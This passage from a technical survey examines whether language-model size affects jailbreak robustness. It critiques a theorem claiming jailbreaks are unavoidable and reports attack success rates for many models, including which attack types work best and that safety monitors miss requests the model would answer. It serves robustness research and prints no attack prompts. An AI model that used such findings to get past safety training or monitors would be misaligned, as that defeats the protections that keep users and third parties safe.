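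An attacker can change a hidden state only by changing the text. Rewording may be unable to move the state in some directions and may move it very far in others, so a ball around the original state describes the threat poorly. There is also evidence that a filter's errors coincide with the model's own. In one comparison in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, a threshold on the refusal direction flagged 94% of the requests that the model refused but only 27% of those it answered.

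*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026; not the Pal whose localisation theorem appeared earlier) measured how jailbreak templates affect hidden states. Using 120 paired examples of refusal and compliance, Pal reduced the hidden states to two dimensions, fitted a linear rule and measured the distance between the class means in standard deviations. The last column of the table gives the error rate that the best linear rule would have at each distance if the classes were Gaussian.

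| Model | Prompts | Distance between class means | Gaussian error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights) | Plain | 6.78 | 0.03% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights) | In templates | 3.97 | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (0.5 billion weights) | Plain | 1.58 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (0.5 billion weights) | In templates | 0.36 | 43% |

The templates reduced the distance by 2.8 standard deviations in the larger model and by 1.2 in the smaller one. The larger model's classes still stayed separate because they started much farther apart. Pal calls this evidence only suggestive, because it covers just two models, one 7.6 times the size of the other, and the class labels come from the models' own behaviour.

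### The argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Su and colleagues try to prove that safety training cannot prevent jailbreaks. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous activity, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query.

For a given concept, they list m possible answers, k of them harmful. A model's response to a prompt is a probability for each answer, which is a point in the probability simplex. The harmful zone contains all points where the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. They take p to be small, because an attacker can keep asking until a harmful answer appears, which takes about 1/p attempts.

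The argument needs three main assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are relevant, whatever the wording.
- Safety training lowers the probability of harmful answers but does not remove them from the list.
- By changing the query, the attacker can move the model's output a distance ε towards the harmful zone.

The theorem concerns a model drawn at random from those that safety training might produce. The probability that an attacker can jailbreak it on this concept is at least

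1 − M · (1 − Φ( a + ε√(m − 1) )), where a = (k − 1 − (m − 1)p) / √((m − 1)p(1 − p)).

M is the largest ratio between the density of the distribution of trained models and that of a uniform distribution over the simplex, among outputs more than ε from the harmful zone.

1. **Measure the harmful zone.** Under the uniform distribution, the share of the simplex in the harmful zone has an exact binomial formula. A normal approximation turns it into Φ(a).
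2. **Enlarge it by ε.** If distance is the sum of absolute changes in probability, enlarging the zone just lowers its threshold from p to p − ε/2. The enlarged zone covers a share of at least about Φ(a + ε√(m − 1)).
3. **Return to trained models.** The models that resist the attack lie outside the enlarged zone. Their probability is at most M times the share of the simplex that remains.

The argument is weakest at its third step. Suppose there are 101 possible answers, 51 of them harmful, and p is 10%. The safe region then makes up less than one part in 10²⁴ of the simplex, even before any attack. A model drawn uniformly would almost certainly give harmful answers to plain requests, but safety-trained models usually refuse them. Real models must therefore be concentrated in a region that is tiny under the uniform distribution. If even 1% of them lie more than ε from the harmful zone, M is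 greater than 10²² and the theorem can't rule out that most of them do. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion fails if safety training concentrates models in an extremely safe region, but whether it does is the question at issue.

M has the same role as the upper bound on class density in Shafahi and colleagues' cube theorem, which also gives no information when the data occupy a tiny volume.

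The assumption about the attacker is also very strong. In the theory of image attacks, the budget limits the change to the input, and a theorem shows that a small change is enough. Here ε limits the change to the output, so the assumption already includes much of what the theorem is meant to prove. If ε is at least 2p, the attacker can reach the harmful zone from every point on the simplex, even without the theorem. With p = 1%, this means moving 1% of the probability from safe answers to harmful ones.

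The proof uses a form of concentration. In von Berg and colleagues' version, the part left uncovered after enlarging a set by ε shrinks like exp(−dε²). Su and colleagues' formula has a similar rate, with the number of possible answers m in place of d. But they calculate it for one set under a uniform distribution, whereas an isoperimetric inequality covers every set. They also do not show that prompts or trained models are concentrated in this way. The theorem is therefore not evidence that concentration of measure causes jailbreaks.

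The theorem also does not include N, and Su and colleagues say they placed no limit on the model's capacity. Their argument led them to test a change to preference training, which normally penalises a model for moving too far from a reference model's answers. For harmful prompts, they instead measured that distance from the reference model's answers to the same prompt with a safety instruction added at the start. This lowered the average success rate of 11 attack types from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another, while a helpfulness score fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. At least some of the original model's vulnerability was therefore avoidable.

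### Text classifiers of different sizes

Howe and colleagues come closest to a clean test of whether vulnerability grows with N. They replaced the last layer of existing language models with a classifier and fine-tuned models of different sizes on the same examples. The Pythia models, all pretrained on the same data, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and the Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Within each family, the attacker could add the same number of tokens for every model.

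Two of the six tasks were detecting spam and judging whether film reviews were positive. Two used people's judgements of which reply was more helpful or less harmful. The last two were artificial: checking whether two strings matched, and whether one word was longer than another. One attack added random tokens, and two others searched for effective ones. The attack success rate was the share of correctly classified texts that the attack made the model get wrong, so

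robust error = standard error + (1 − standard error) × attack success rate.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, one search attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion weights raised the attack's success rate. Size made no clear difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

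The texts were the same at every size, so their concentration can't by itself explain these differences.

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from more than 90% to less than 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of all sizes.

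Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, so they made better use of each attacked example. But each round took more computation, and larger models needed more in total than smaller ones. Larger models that started out more robust kept their advantage, but adversarial training did not widen it.

The training also had to match the attack in some respects. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia spam classifiers against tokens added at the end of the text, then tested them with tokens added elsewhere. With tokens 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. With tokens at the beginning, the training gave little protection to models of any size. Robust error under one set of allowed changes can therefore be a poor predictor of robust error under another, even when both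 allow the same number of tokens.

Howe and colleagues also compared the compute needed for attack and defence. For every Pythia model on the spam task, when the compute used for adversarial training doubled, the attacker needed more compute to keep a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. Doubling both sides' compute therefore favoured the attacker. As models grew, attacks required more compute relative to the defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues, but this extrapolates beyond the models they tested.

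They also attacked safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models with harmful requests that the models initially refused. For these models, the success rate fell steadily with model size. They attribute this to larger models learning more from the same amount of safety training, which would match their results for classifiers, but they did not vary the safety training to test it.

### Size and jailbreaks in chat models

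Comparisons of published chat models are harder to interpret, because the models usually differ in training as well as size. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion weights. It used 70 harmful questions, asked directly and with a range of jailbreak methods. The rank correlation between size and average attack success was only +0.11. Treating the models as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.15 to +0.36, though models from the same family are not really independent.

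Larger models were more vulnerable to two of the more sophisticated attacks, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50. In the SmolLM2 family, one of these attacks succeeded on 34% of questions against the 360-million-weight model and 61% against the 1.7-billion-weight model. Wang and colleagues think larger models are better at following complicated prompts, including malicious ones.

Any wrong label counts as a successful attack on a two-class classifier, but a jailbreak fails if the model cannot follow the prompt well enough to give a harmful answer. MobiLlama-0.5B answered 53% of direct harmful questions, so the 1.4% success rate of a multi-turn jailbreak against it was not a sign of safety. Extra capability can therefore raise the measured success rate of an attack even if the model is no worse at recognising harm.

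Wang and colleagues also compared models by the amount of text used in pretraining. Direct requests and one simple token-based attack tended to succeed less often against models trained on more tokens (correlations of −0.49 and −0.52). For two more advanced attacks, the correlations were slightly positive (+0.14 and +0.15). This partly resembles vulnerability from too few samples, but pretraining text is not a set of labelled safety examples, and models trained on more text may also have had better safety training.

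A smaller comparison by Niloy and Rahaman (2026), *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found a stronger correlation but provides weaker evidence. It tested seven models with between 3 and 14 billion weights on 250 prompts each. Larger models tended to be harder to jailbreak (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness, but a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.94 to +0.22, so the data are compatible with a strong protective effect as well as with none.

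They relied mainly on another language model to judge the responses, and had not validated it against human labels. It rated 29.1% of responses as harmful or partly harmful, but only 2.6% as fully harmful. A second, rule-based judge gave Llama-3.1-8B a success rate of 40.8% instead of 18.4%, partly because it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. The rule-based scores still give almost the same correlation with size, −0.63.

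Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences in training. Pal tested 12 models on 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates. The table shows the success rates for the two families with several model sizes.

| Model | Plain requests | Requests in templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% |
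| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% |

Even here, the models differed in more than size. Pal ran the smaller models locally in compressed form and the large ones through online services, with different settings for generating text. The Llama models also come from two generations. The automatic judge agreed less with a human reviewer on models with high success rates, though the gap between small and large models remained when Pal subtracted the share of incoherent replies.

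Pal found that the templates raised the log-odds of success by a fairly similar amount for all 12 models, between 1.7 and 2.9. In the Gaussian mixture, an attack of fixed strength adds ε/σ to Φ⁻¹(error), so the theory suggests using that slightly different scale. On that scale, the shifts in Pal's data range from 0.8 to 1.7, averaging 1.4 for the six smaller models and 1.0 for the six larger ones. The larger models failed less often without the templates and also seem to have been affected less by them. The second difference is uncertain because most of the larger models failed on only 2% to 3% of plain requests, so a few false positives from the judge would make their shifts look too small.

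Other comparisons within model families do not show the same steady improvement. *JailBound (2026)* reports the highest attack success rates for middle-sized models in three series: 14 billion weights for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma. Pal also cites HarmBench results, which show no link between size and robustness within families from 7 to 70 billion weights. In another study that Pal cites, a token-search attack succeeded more often on larger distilled DeepSeek models, from about 33% at 1.5 billion weights to 55% at 32 billion.

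Xu and colleagues included much larger models in a comparison of 13 attacks. The average success rate was 61.8% against Qwen3-235B, 61.6% against DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and 61.9% against the much smaller Mistral-7B. Llama-3-8B was more robust, at 41.6%. The rates were lower still for three closed models, at 16.8% for o1-mini, 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Xu and colleagues attribute the closed models' lower rates to extensive adversarial testing and to safety training, which taught some models to reason about safety rules before answering. They did not vary these factors separately, and the developers have not published the closed models' sizes.

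Even the more robust models had severe weaknesses. One attack that disguises a request as a different task succeeded 79.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% against o1-mini. The models compared date from 2023 to 2025, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

The choice of attacks also strongly affects these figures. Attacks on DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 61.6% of the time in this comparison, but only 12.0% of the time with Pal's templates. That difference of about 50 percentage points is almost as large as the 58-point difference Pal found between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.
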